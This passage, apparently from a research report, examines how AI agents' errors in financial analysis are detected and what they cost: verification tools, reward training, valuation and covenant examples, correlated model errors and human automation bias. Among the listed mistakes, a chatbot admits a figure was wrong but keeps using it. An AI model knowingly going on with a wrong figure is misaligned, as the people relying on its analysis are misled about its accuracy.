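An agent's answer usually contains more than one number, and the question may not name a formula. Guan and colleagues tested FinVerify on 357 such answers from a dataset by the company Snorkel AI, of which 190 were wrong. A language model sorted the errors by cause, without human checks. It attributed 145 to missing or wrong evidence, 32 to a wrong definition, method or interpretation, and two to arithmetic or signs. Rerunning the agents' calculations would therefore have caught very few of the errors. For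 example, one agent used the wrong table and reported that Walmart's income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%.

FinVerify runs up to five kinds of check. They cover whether each source was public at the time, whether it contains the number, whether the inputs are comparable, whether the arithmetic is right and whether the formula fits the question. It accepts an answer only if every check that applies to it passes. The results were:

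| Method | Wrong answers accepted (of 190) | Correct answers rejected (of 167) | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 190 | 0 | 0 |
| LLM judge | 120 | 12 | 1 |
| FinVerify | 21 | 65 | 67 |

FinVerify let through far fewer wrong answers than the judge, but it accepted only 69 of the 167 correct ones. Of the 90 answers it accepted, 23% were wrong. The comparison also favors FinVerify because it could read the underlying filing tables, while the judge saw only the record of the agent's work. The researchers also designed the five checks after studying the same 190 errors.

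Both methods used Claude Haiku 4.5 wherever they needed a language model. As a judge, it accepted 63% of the wrong answers here, but on the 600 questions by Hall and colleagues it rejected 247 of the 501 correct answers. The same judge can be far too lenient on one task and far too strict on another, so a firm would have to measure the judge's error rates on the kind of question the firm asks.

FinVerify depends heavily on filed data. On TAT-QA, whose questions come with only a short text and a table, it rejected 4 of the 54 wrong numerical answers and accepted 43.

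### Training models to make fewer unsupported claims

A different approach is to train the model that writes the answers. Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification*, did this with two small models, using a method they call RLFKV. During training, another model splits each answer into units made up of an entity, a metric, a value and a date. It then checks whether the retrieved documents support each unit. If n units fail, the reward for faithfulness is

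r = e^(−η · min(n, γ))

where η sets how quickly the reward falls and γ limits the penalty. With η at 0.5, for instance, an answer would earn 1 with no unsupported units, 0.61 with one and 0.37 with two.

This reward depends on the number of errors, not their share of the answer, so a model could get the full reward by writing almost nothing. The researchers therefore added a second reward, which is 1 if the answer has at least as many units as the original model's answer and 0 otherwise. The final reward is the average of the two, so an empty answer would get 0.5 and a fully supported answer with enough units would get 1.

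The models were tested on descriptions of stock data and on a broader set that also covers funds and economic indicators. GPT-4o scored each answer 100, 60 or 0 for faithfulness.

| Test and model | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after (both rewards) | Units per answer before | Units after (first reward only) | Units after (both rewards) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks, Llama 3.1 8B | 80.0 | 83.6 | 11.4 | 10.3 | 11.7 |
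| Stocks, Qwen3-8B | 86.5 | 89.5 | 13.4 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| Broader set, Llama 3.1 8B | 80.5 | 82.1 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 8.1 |
| Broader set, Qwen3-8B | 90.2 | 93.3 | 10.8 | 11.2 | 12.3 |

Without the second reward, the models produced about 10% fewer units about stocks than before training, but slightly more on the broader set. With both rewards, the number of units rose in every case, and faithfulness improved by 1.6 to 3.6 points.

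These gains are modest. Of the errors that the researchers found in the trained models' answers, 55% were missing dates and 28% were wrong dates. The second reward could also discourage models from abstaining, though the study did not measure this. A model that declines to give a figure where the original model guessed will have fewer units and lose the reward.

### Coverage and false accepts

Coverage is the share of answers on which a checker reaches a decision instead of abstaining. Results on the 600 answers by Claude Haiku 4.5 can be compared directly because Guan and colleagues reused the answers and labels that Hall and colleagues had released. The last column shows the results if a person reviews every answer the checker does not accept.

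| Method | Coverage | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Abstentions | Answers left to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 99.5% | 96 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| LLM judge | 99.5% | 4 | 247 | 3 | 342 |
| FinVerify | 99.3% | 1 | 17 | 4 | 115 |
| VeriFin | 98.8% | 0 | 46 | 7 | 145 |

All four checks have nearly the same coverage, yet the judge leaves about three times as much work as FinVerify. Coverage counts wrong rejections as decisions, so it is a poor measure of usefulness unless the false rejects are also known. VeriFin prevented one more false accept than FinVerify but required 30 more reviews.

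The other methods don't fit into this table. FinGround and the detectors tested by Chen and colleagues always give a verdict. FinGround rewrites a claim when evidence is missing, where VeriFin would abstain. Its miss rate of about 10% is also per claim, so the share of long answers with at least one missed error would be higher. RLFKV gives no verdicts, so a firm would still need a checker for the trained model's answers.

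The trade-off between review work and missed errors is much worse on the harder agent answers. FinVerify would send 267 of the 357 answers to a person for review, including 169 of the 190 wrong ones. A random selection of 267 answers would include about 142 wrong ones, so FinVerify's advantage is fairly small. The judge would send only 82 answers for review but miss 120 wrong ones.

The better choice depends on how many reviews it is worth doing to prevent one wrong answer. FinVerify requires 185 more reviews than the judge and stops 99 more wrong answers, or about 1.9 extra reviews for each. Reviewing the remaining 90 answers as well would catch the last 21 wrong ones, at about 4.3 reviews each. If preventing a wrong answer is worth less than about two reviews, the judge is a better choice than FinVerify. If it is worth more than about four, it is better to have a person check every answer.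 These figures assume that reviewers catch every error they are shown, which is optimistic.

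## How does a wrong figure change a valuation, a risk assessment or a trade?

Suppose a bank has lent money to an invented company on condition that its net debt stays at or below 4.5 times its annual earnings. The loan agreement measures earnings as EBITDA, which means earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. An agent reads the company's filings and finds debt of $3,000 million, cash of $400 million and EBITDA of $650 million. It calculates a leverage ratio of

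(3,000 − 400) / 650 = 4.0

and reports that the company is within its limit. But the $3,000 million is only the debt due in more than a year. Another line of the balance sheet shows the current portion, $500 million due within 12 months. The correct ratio is

(3,000 + 500 − 400) / 650 ≈ 4.77

so the company has broken the limit. The agent copied every number correctly and made no mistake in the arithmetic, but it took one kind of debt for all of it.

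Lenders call a limit like this a covenant. Breaking one often gives creditors more control over the borrower (Gun, 2026, *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*). Some covenants apply at every test date, and others apply only before the company takes certain actions, such as borrowing more or paying a dividend. In one filing, the loan agreement caps leverage at 4.00 at the end of each quarter, but this limit appears only in an exhibit. An agent that read only the main text of the annual report could calculate the ratio correctly but would have no limit to compare it with.

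### Errors that cross a threshold

With EBITDA of $650 million, a limit of 4.5 allows net debt of up to $2,925 million, which is $325 million more than the agent's figure. If the agent left out $500 million of debt, the company is therefore over the limit, but if it left out $300 million, the true ratio is 4.46 and the company is still within it. Adding the $63 million of bank loans that Claude Opus 5.5 left out of Exxon Mobil's debt would raise this company's ratio only from 4.0 to 4.1. If the reported ratio had been 4.45, however, the same $63 million would have put the company over the limit.

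When a bank averages the leverage of 100 borrowers, ratios that are too high partly cancel ratios that are too low. An error in one borrower's ratio isn't offset this way when the bank decides on that borrower's loan. Averaging also doesn't cancel errors that are all in the same direction. Omitted debt, for example, always makes a borrower look safer.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, measured both kinds of change. They took 300 management discussions from quarterly reports and 297 earnings calls, all from large US companies, and had GPT-5.4-mini summarize them. Two other models then read either the full source or the summary and gave probabilities for three calls on the stock: bearish, neutral or bullish. If p is the set of probabilities after reading the source and q the set after reading the summary, the size of the shift is

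d = ½ · Σ |q(v) − p(v)|

summed over the three calls v. Suppose the probability of "bullish" falls from 55% to 40% and "neutral" rises from 45% to 60%. The shift is 0.15 and the call changes. If "bullish" falls from 95% to 80% instead, the shift is also 0.15 but the call stays the same.

The average shift for management discussions was 0.153, and the models changed their judgment for 31.5% of them. For earnings calls, they changed it for 24.9%. Some of this is random variation, since the models also changed their judgment for 7.0% of the discussions and 5.7% of the earnings calls when they reread the full source.

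Many of the changes seem to come from missing context rather than false statements. Caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts made up 25% of the facts in the management discussions but only 9% of those in the summaries. Adding the missing context back restored the original call in 37% of the cases where it had changed. Adding the same number of other facts from the same filing did so in only 16% to 19%. In the loan example, a summary that mentions the long-term debt but omits the current portion would mislead the bank without containing a false sentence.

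The study has no human decision-makers, and the call based on the full source isn't necessarily right. Lee and colleagues also report a test in a commercial forecasting product, where ordinary summaries made forecasts of stock returns worse. Forecasts from summaries that another model had compared with the source were 8.3% better than those from the full text, but the paper gives only these relative changes.

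### Forty claims in one report

A low error rate per claim can still leave an error in most reports. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that a report with 40 claims contains at least one is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

One mistake can make several claims wrong, so errors are often not independent. An agent that misses the current portion of debt will get total debt, leverage and the value of the shares wrong. Errors then cluster in fewer reports, with more in each. They are also harder to notice because the wrong figures are consistent with one another.

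The results of *AgenticFinBench* fit this pattern. If DuMate's errors were independent, about 61% of its answers would contain a hallucinated claim, given their average length and its rate of such claims, but the auditor found one in only 41.7%. The share was also lower than predicted for the other seven configurations in the earlier table. Clustering is probably not the only reason, because variation in answer length also lowers the share.

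Most claims in a report do not affect a given decision. The verdict on the loan depends on four figures: debt, cash, EBITDA and the limit. At a 2% error rate, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is about 8%, and only some of those errors would change the verdict. If a bank wants to check only part of a report, these four figures are the obvious ones to check first.

### Valuations: error or disagreement?

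Every error in a valuation's inputs, however small, changes the result. A simple method divides next year's expected free cash flow by the difference between the discount rate (the annual return investors require) and the long-run growth rate. This gives the value of the business, and subtracting net debt gives the value of the shares.

In the earlier free cash flow example, an agent missed a correction and reported $422.2 million instead of $400.2 million. Suppose an analyst expects next year's cash flow to match the reported figure, and uses a discount rate of 9%, growth of 3% and net debt of $2 billion:

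| | Value of the business | Value of the shares | Change in share value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct figures | $6,670 million | $4,670 million | |
| Correction to cash flow missed | $7,037 million | $5,037 million | +8% |
| $500 million of debt left out | $6,670 million | $5,170 million | +11% |
| Discount rate of 7.53% | $8,834 million | $6,834 million | +46% |
| Discount rate of 10.47% | $5,357 million | $3,357 million | −28% |

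The 5.5% cash flow error becomes an 8% error in the value of the shares because the debt stays the same. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a median difference of 1.47 percentage points between the discount rates two professionals use to value the same company. Changing the discount rate by that amount has a much larger effect than either error.

In one study, researchers used 137 professional valuation models covering 65 companies, with two or three for each company. They treated one model as the answer key and graded another of the same company against it on up to nine quantities, including forecast revenue, the discount rate and the share price. Across 108 comparisons, the median score was 0.33, meaning a third of the quantities matched within the usual tolerances. The risk-free interest rate, which anyone can look up, matched in 66% of comparisons,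 the implied share price in 24% and the discount rate in 13%. The median gap in share price was 25%.

Some of this disagreement could come from valuations made at different times, but none of the 14 price comparisons based on the same year's accounts agreed within 10%. Some could also come from the professionals' own mistakes, not all of which the study could remove. A benchmark that marks an agent wrong for using a different discount rate from one analyst's would fail most analysts too.

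Lu and colleagues built GAUGE, a benchmark that grades facts and assumptions differently. Code checks anything with a definite answer, such as whether the balance sheet balances. For some assumptions, including the discount rate, the benchmark compares the agent's value with the range professionals use. An LLM judge grades qualities such as whether the revenue forecast follows from the company's business. A serious structural failure caps the whole score. One workbook passed 96% of its checks, but its balance sheet did not balance in any of the five forecast years, so it could score no more than 40 out of 100.

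All 24 agents passed a larger share of the mechanical checks than of the judgment checks, with a median gap of 26 percentage points. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, passed 93% of the mechanical checks and 78% of the judgment checks. Its overall score was 53.4, compared with 88.3 for senior analysts, 66.0 for junior analysts and 43.2 for finance students. The analysts and students took more than three hours per task, while the agent took about 20 minutes. Newer models may do better.

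An assumption can fall within the range professionals use and still have no reasoning behind it. Of the discount rates the agents chose, 40% were multiples of half a percentage point, compared with 12% in professional workbooks, which suggests that agents often picked a round number instead of deriving one. A reader can correct a wrong debt figure from the filing, but to judge an assumed discount rate of 9%, the reader needs to see the agent's reasons and how much the value changes at 8% or 10%.

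### Data from the wrong company

Researchers can measure how much a wrong figure harms a prediction by changing only that figure. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, came close to this with quarterly reports from 2001 to 2024. They had the model Qwen3-32B read management's discussion and score how well the stock would do compared with the market. In some runs, they also gave it the company's rank on measures such as revenue, debt and cash flow among companies that filed on the same day. In others, they gave it another company's data. They hid names and dates in all runs.

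The table shows the average correlation between the ranking of the model's scores and the ranking of the actual returns, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match:

| Information supplied | First trading day after the filing became public | Following day |
|---|---|---|
| Text and the right company's data | 0.072 | 0.028 |
| Text only | 0.062 | 0.021 |
| Text and another company's data | 0.049 | 0.011 |

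For reports that came out before the market closed, the first column refers to the filing day itself. The wrong company's data made the ranking worse than no data. The gap between right and wrong data is statistically reliable on both days, but the paper doesn't test the gap between wrong data and none. One wrong figure would probably have a smaller effect, because the experiment replaced a whole block of data. All the correlations are low, as expected for stock returns, and the test doesn't measure how much money a trader would have lost.

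### Four chatbots and 35 Spanish stocks

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested live predictions in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 companies in Spain's Ibex 35 index every month from April 2025 to January 2026. For each chatbot, they formed a portfolio that bought the five highest-scoring stocks and bet against the five lowest-scoring ones.

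They used three ways of prompting. The first was a simple request for stocks likely to beat the market. The second was a structured prompt that set out 12 measures, their weights and the need for recent data. In the third, a person reviewed the answers to the structured prompt and had the chatbot correct its mistakes. (The paper calls this chain-of-thought reasoning, a term that usually means a model working step by step on its own.)

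The researchers sorted the mistakes they saw into four classes:

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Finding data | Used the accounts of Amadeus Fire AG for Amadeus IT Group; gave a closing price of 18.40 that appeared in no data; combined 2025 earnings with a 2024 share price |
| Understanding finance | Treated a low price-to-earnings ratio as a bad sign instead of a possible bargain; turned the word "overvalued" into a ratio of 22; added up figures in dollars and euros |
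| Calculating | Produced a weighted score of 0.71 when the correct score was 0.56; replaced missing earnings with zero |
| Checking and explaining its own work | Admitted that a figure was wrong but kept using it; gave every bank the same score of 0.85 |

Not all of these mistakes would change a trade. No single measure has a weight above 12%, so a wrong price-to-earnings ratio can move a stock's final score by 0.12 at most. The error in the weighted score was larger, at 0.15. Either error changes the portfolio only if it moves the stock into or out of the top or bottom five. Giving every bank a score of 0.85 could be worse, because it could put several banks into the portfolio at once.

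The average results for the four chatbots were:

| | Simple request | Structured prompt | Structured prompt with human correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly return above the index | 0.35% | 2.24% | 3.04% |
| Information ratio (return above the index divided by its volatility) | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Correct predictions of which stocks would beat the index | 55.4% | 57.9% | 57.1% |

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk conclude that chatbots can beat the market but need substantial human oversight to do it reliably. The errors they list are a good reason for oversight, but the returns are weak evidence that oversight is needed, because most of the improvement came from the structured prompt, before any human corrections.

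Human correction raised monthly returns by 0.8 percentage points, but the corrected method got about 12 fewer of its 1,400 predictions right than the uncorrected one. Returns can rise while accuracy falls because the portfolios contain only ten of the 35 stocks, and one large price move can outweigh several small ones. With so few stocks, luck can also have a large effect on returns.

Ten months is too short to separate skill from luck. The published ratios imply that a corrected portfolio's return above the index typically varied by 3 to 5 percentage points from month to month, so the ten-month average has a standard error of 1 to 2 points, more than the 0.8-point gain. The portfolios with and without correction probably held many of the same stocks, which may make the gain less uncertain than this, but the paper doesn't test it. It also doesn't mention trading costs.

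The design can't show what the wrong figures cost. The researchers did not publish error rates because these depend heavily on the prompt and the model. During correction, the chatbot got more chances to revise its answer and a person pointed out mistakes, so the effects of the two can't be separated. The reviewer made some corrections after the first trading day of the month and could have seen how prices were moving, although the rules allowed only earlier information. A better test would correct one wrong figure at a time and compare the portfolios before and after.

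Better information doesn't guarantee a better return over a few months. Giving ChatGPT and Perplexity official filings raised their average monthly excess return over the index from 1.9% to 2.7% with the structured prompt, but lowered it from about 3.3% to 2.9% with human correction.

### Evidence from lending

There is less evidence on credit decisions. *MortarBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that process mortgage applications, examined 36 wrong answers by Gemini to questions about applicants' bank transactions. A third were wrong because the model put a transaction in the wrong category, such as counting a personal loan as a "buy now, pay later" purchase. In 28%, the model failed to match amounts, for instance by accepting rent payments that added up to more than the application stated. In 22%, it lacked relevant knowledge, for instance assuming that all wire transfers are international.

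Any of these could make an applicant look more or less able to repay, but the breakdown does not show whether a lender would have decided differently. The loan example shows how such an error could matter, but it does not show how often it does, and none of the studies here traces an agent's wrong figure to an approved loan, a refusal or a default.

Gun provides better evidence on covenant limits, which are one input to credit decisions. Four open-weight models searched the same selected passages of 15,600 annual reports for numerical limits, using the same rules. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI checked the results by reading a sample of the reports in full. About 5% of the reports in which all four models had found no limit did contain one. All four models missed the limit in roughly one in eight of the reports that contained one.

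All 16 cases of this kind in the sample came from rules the models shared, such as which passages to read or which clauses to count. None came from a model overlooking a clause. A bank that sent a report for human review only when the models disagreed would have missed all of these limits. The full-text readings also came from language models, so the rates are estimates.

### When many institutions make the same mistake

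If ten banks each have a 5% chance of missing the same borrower's current debt, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten trillion. If they all use the same agent with the same search tool, that chance could be close to 5%.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for this effect. If N agents make errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between them, the variance of their average error is

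(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second does not. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. By the formula, ten copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models to about 2.2.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Some of this correlation would appear even between unrelated models, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. A figure in a filing isn't uncertain in this way, so these correlations may not apply to errors in reading filings.

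Using models from different companies may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes when they come from the same company or are larger. Ross and colleagues also found more similar behavior among more capable models. They found no clear effect of sharing a company, but they tested only seven models, too few to rule one out. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) warns that if 21 portfolio-building agents share one model, their apparent diversification can turn into "a single hidden bet". The risk is smaller in that system because the agents use different fixed formulas to build the portfolios.

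Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for one asset whose true value they controlled. When language-model traders had accurate information, prices followed the true value more closely as more of them joined. The researchers then gave every trader the same false commentary that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its level with random traders alone.

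This result shows that shared false information can do more damage than random trading, but the size of the effect depends on the setup. Every trader received the commentary in every round, with an instruction to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measured whether models follow instructions. Real traders use different sources and can learn from their losses.

None of these studies gives direct evidence that several institutions have acted on the same wrong figure from the same model, but a recent case shows how a single error could reach many investors. In June 2026, the Chinese broker Founder Securities published a property report describing a government meeting on housing policy on 7 June. No such meeting took place that day, and the wording matched an official account of a meeting on 7 June 2024, according to *AI幻觉酿“研报乌龙” 券商投研乱象待治理* (2026), an article in China's *Economic Information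 Daily* (经济参考报). People in the industry suspect that an analyst relied on an AI tool, but nobody has confirmed the cause. The article does not report whether anyone traded on the claim.

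## Do people and firms catch the errors before acting on them?

In the loan example, the bank would lose nothing if a credit officer looked at the balance sheet and noticed the missing $500 million of debt. But people often show automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it.

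Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong output, as when the officer accepts a leverage ratio of 4.0 even though the balance sheet shows more debt than that ratio implies. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when the agent lists three concerns about the borrower but not the broken covenant, and the officer looks into only those three. An automatic checker can also cause errors of omission, because someone who reviews only the answers that FinVerify rejects will not see the wrong ones it accepts.

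People can also trust a tool too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Both groups were more likely to dismiss correct advice from an AI than to follow incorrect advice. A credit officer with the same tendency would waste time redoing correct work and might replace correct figures with wrong ones.

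### An experiment with company reports

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to checking a financial agent's figures. Participants were 2,784 people in the United States, recruited online, who saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure for one year and one type of emission, "according to the AI", and participants had to decide whether it was correct. The rules for a correct figure were at the bottom of every screen.

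The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same task. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. How often participants caught an error depended on its type:

| Error in the suggested figure | Caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the table, but for another year or type of emission | about 77% |
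| A figure that breaks the task's rules, such as the rule that it must cover the whole company | 31% |

The middle row shows a "right number, wrong account" error. The last row resembles the Exxon Mobil case, where the reader has to find the number on the page and also know what counts as current debt. In *NumTrace*, most of the best agents' failed claims were wrong-account errors, and copying mistakes were rare. The errors that agents still make are therefore mostly the types that people found harder to catch.

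Participants also rejected correct figures. The figure suggested for a table from BlackBerry was right, but only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Doing so required knowing the difference between two methods of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Overall, participants judged about two-thirds of the suggested figures correctly. Rejecting every figure would have given a score of 57%, because four of the seven were wrong.

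Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure. This group rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* correctly says that people corrected fewer errors when correcting took more effort, but it doesn't mention that their overall accuracy was no lower.

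People with a favorable view of AI missed more errors than skeptics did. This is a correlation among the minority of participants who had answered an attitude survey a week earlier. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. Neither did the quality of the first three suggestions, which were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the misses came from automation bias. Many participants may have missed the rule-based errors because they did not understand the rules. The difference matters to a firm choosing a remedy, because training would help reviewers who don't know the definitions but might do little for those who know them and don't apply them.

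### Learning from past mistakes

A reviewer who has seen an agent fail should check its work more carefully. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how strongly people react to such failures. The 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success.

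If participants expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, the chance to use it would be worth $0.50 times its success rate:

| Failures seen | Average bid | Value at the same failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 in 10 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 in 10 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the tool's value falls by 44% but the average bid falls by only 22%, so participants reacted in the right direction but not very strongly. They also bid well below the tool's value when it seldom failed. The comparison is rough because participants wrote their own instructions for the new diagrams and may have expected a different success rate.

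The researchers predicted that failures on simple diagrams would put people off more than failures on complex ones. The average bids were $0.23 and $0.25, too close to confirm this. If the result carries over to finance, an agent that builds a complicated valuation correctly but misreads a simple debt figure won't make people especially wary.

Participants in this experiment saw every failure, whereas a working analyst learns only of the errors that somebody notices, as in the FinGround pilot. If reviewers overlook most errors of definition, the agent will seem more accurate than it is, and they may check it less over time.

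### Do experts do better?

Experts seem less prone to automation bias when they work on familiar tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews experiments on AI advice, including seven in which experts did something close to their real work. Four of the seven found no automation bias, and three found much weaker evidence of it than other studies had. Most of the experiments that found clear automation bias gave online workers tasks they had no knowledge of and no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend.

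The survey suggests that these workers had no incentive to review the advice properly. The bonus offered by Beck and colleagues didn't help, though, so knowledge of the task may matter more than money. (The bonus was small, and 90% of the participants could not win it.)

Experts still sometimes give up correct judgments. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's on whether the percentage was above or below 25%. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38, so on this question the advice caused slightly more errors than it corrected.

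The study reports a 7% rate of automation bias (38 of 560 assessments). But the 560 include assessments where the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow, so the rate among those with wrong advice must be higher. Time pressure did not make experts follow wrong advice more often, but when they did, their estimates were further off.

Experiments on financial decisions show both too much and too little trust:

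- **Investors.** Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points. One that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30 points, and it was just as persuasive when participants knew that a bank with an interest in the sale provided it.
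- **Loan officers.** In a field experiment described in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when someone encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations.
- **Auditors.** Two experiments described by Gies Business (2026), the business school of the University of Illinois, found that auditors discounted good advice based on AI when it made them feel that their own skills were inadequate.

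The chatbot in the fund experiment was promoting a product, so the result measures persuasion more than people's ability to notice an accidental error. It still suggests that a well-argued recommendation can outweigh a comparison people could have made themselves.

What a supervisor tells reviewers may also matter. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which believing a data tool was sophisticated could bias auditors' conclusions. The effect disappeared when a supervisor had expressed concern that auditors were not sensitive enough to evidence of a misstatement.

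Reviewers sometimes have a reason not to check for errors. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for loans or jobs. Some got recommendations from a program that ignored gender and nationality, and others from one that favored men and Germans. The second group was warned that relying on the program could lead them to discriminate, but both groups were equally likely to follow the recommendations they got.

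The participants may not have overlooked a fault. In the researchers' tests for the lending task, the discriminatory program predicted applicants' behavior more accurately (92% compared with 85%), and participants earned more when they chose well. *Preference for Explainable AI* found a similar conflict among people acting as loan officers on real $10,000 loans. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions but avoided explanations, which could have revealed that the AI penalized women and non-white borrowers. An analyst whose bonus depends on closing a deal might be equally reluctant to check a favorable figure.

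None of these experiments had professional analysts check an agent's report against company filings, so the share of errors they would catch is unknown. Analysts would probably do better than the public did on the emissions tables, especially on definitions, but they would have to find the evidence themselves.

### Why checking is expensive

*FinanceQA* (2025), a benchmark for financial analysis, states that double-checking an analysis often takes longer than doing it from scratch. It offers no measurements, but the claim is plausible. To check an agent's work properly, a reviewer has to find the right filing, read the right line and redo the calculation, as someone starting from scratch would, and also work out what the agent did.

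A quick check can miss an error. A reader can confirm in a minute that the 256 in GPT-6 Astra's answer about Take-Two appears in a filing, but must find the group's other reports to see the mistake.

A reviewer with 30 minutes to check a report containing 40 claims would have 45 seconds for each. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven figures, with the table already in front of them, and still missed nearly a quarter of the figures taken from the wrong year or category.

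A reviewer can't save time by checking only the suspicious claims, because wrong claims read as smoothly as right ones. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on correct ones. If they had suspected the wrong suggestions, they would probably have spent longer on them.

Checking also turns up fewer errors per hour as agents improve. If 2% of claims are wrong and each check takes five minutes, a reviewer spends a little over four hours for each error in the material. If 0.2% are wrong, the reviewer spends almost 42 hours. Few people can stay alert for that long with nothing to find, and few managers would pay for it unless the error could be very costly.

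An agent can make checking faster by showing the source line next to each figure, so the reviewer doesn't have to search for it. The reviewer still has to decide whether it is the right line, because the models Nandula tested sometimes quoted a genuine line but gave a wrong answer.

An agent can also abstain when it is unsure, so that people know where to concentrate. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that abstention reduced the harm from wrong advice but led clinicians to miss more of the conditions they were looking for. Analysts could similarly miss problems if they take a blank cell in a spreadsheet to mean that there is nothing to report.

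### What finance professionals report

The most quoted figure on how often errors escape review comes from a survey by Macabacus, which sells software for building and checking financial models. According to *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client* (2026), 62% of respondents believed that "an AI-generated error has reached a client or internal decision-maker" over the previous year, though the title mentions only clients.

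The Macabacus survey measures what people believe, without a count of actual errors. The company describes it as a survey of its 75,000 users, but the announcement does not give the number of respondents. People who have had trouble with AI may have been more likely to respond, and Macabacus benefits if firms worry about unchecked output.

Many of the 62% were guessing, since 46% said an error had "probably" ended up in finished work without anyone catching it, according to the announcement. It is unclear whether this means 46% of the 62%, as Randall (2026) treats it in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, or 46% of all respondents, as the announcement's wording suggests. The rest of the 62%, who presumably knew of an actual error, would be about 33% of all respondents in the first case and 16% in the second. Randall's headline is also too strong, because the survey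 counted people rather than firms and several respondents may work at the same firm.

Some of the other answers describe current practice, which respondents know more about:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Use AI daily or weekly for financial models and client presentations | 87% |
| Spend at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated work before it goes to a client | 85% |
| Have approved tools, accuracy checks, brand rules and review procedures in place | 23% |
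| Analysts and associates who say AI has made them more confident in their work | 43% |
| Vice presidents, directors and managing directors who say the same | 29% |

The gap in confidence matters because of how these firms divide the work. *FinanceQA* notes that senior staff generally do not do calculations themselves and rely on junior analysts for figures they can defend. If a junior analyst trusts the agent and a senior one trusts the analyst, a wrong figure can pass two reviews without anyone checking it against the filing. The seniors' lower confidence suggests at least some of them see the risk.

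In a survey by Workiva, which sells corporate reporting software, 26% of executives said that internal audits had detected AI errors that reached outsiders or board members (*One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences*, 2026). These reports are somewhat better evidence than a belief that an error probably occurred, but they depend on what executives remember and choose to disclose, and they exclude errors that the audits missed. In the same survey, 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output that no person had reviewed.

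### Errors that got through

The best-documented failures of review come from large consulting and accounting firms. In 2025, Deloitte refunded the Australian government part of its fee for a report that contained AI-generated errors. Later that year, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) described similar suspected errors in a health care report that cost a Canadian province nearly $1.6 million.

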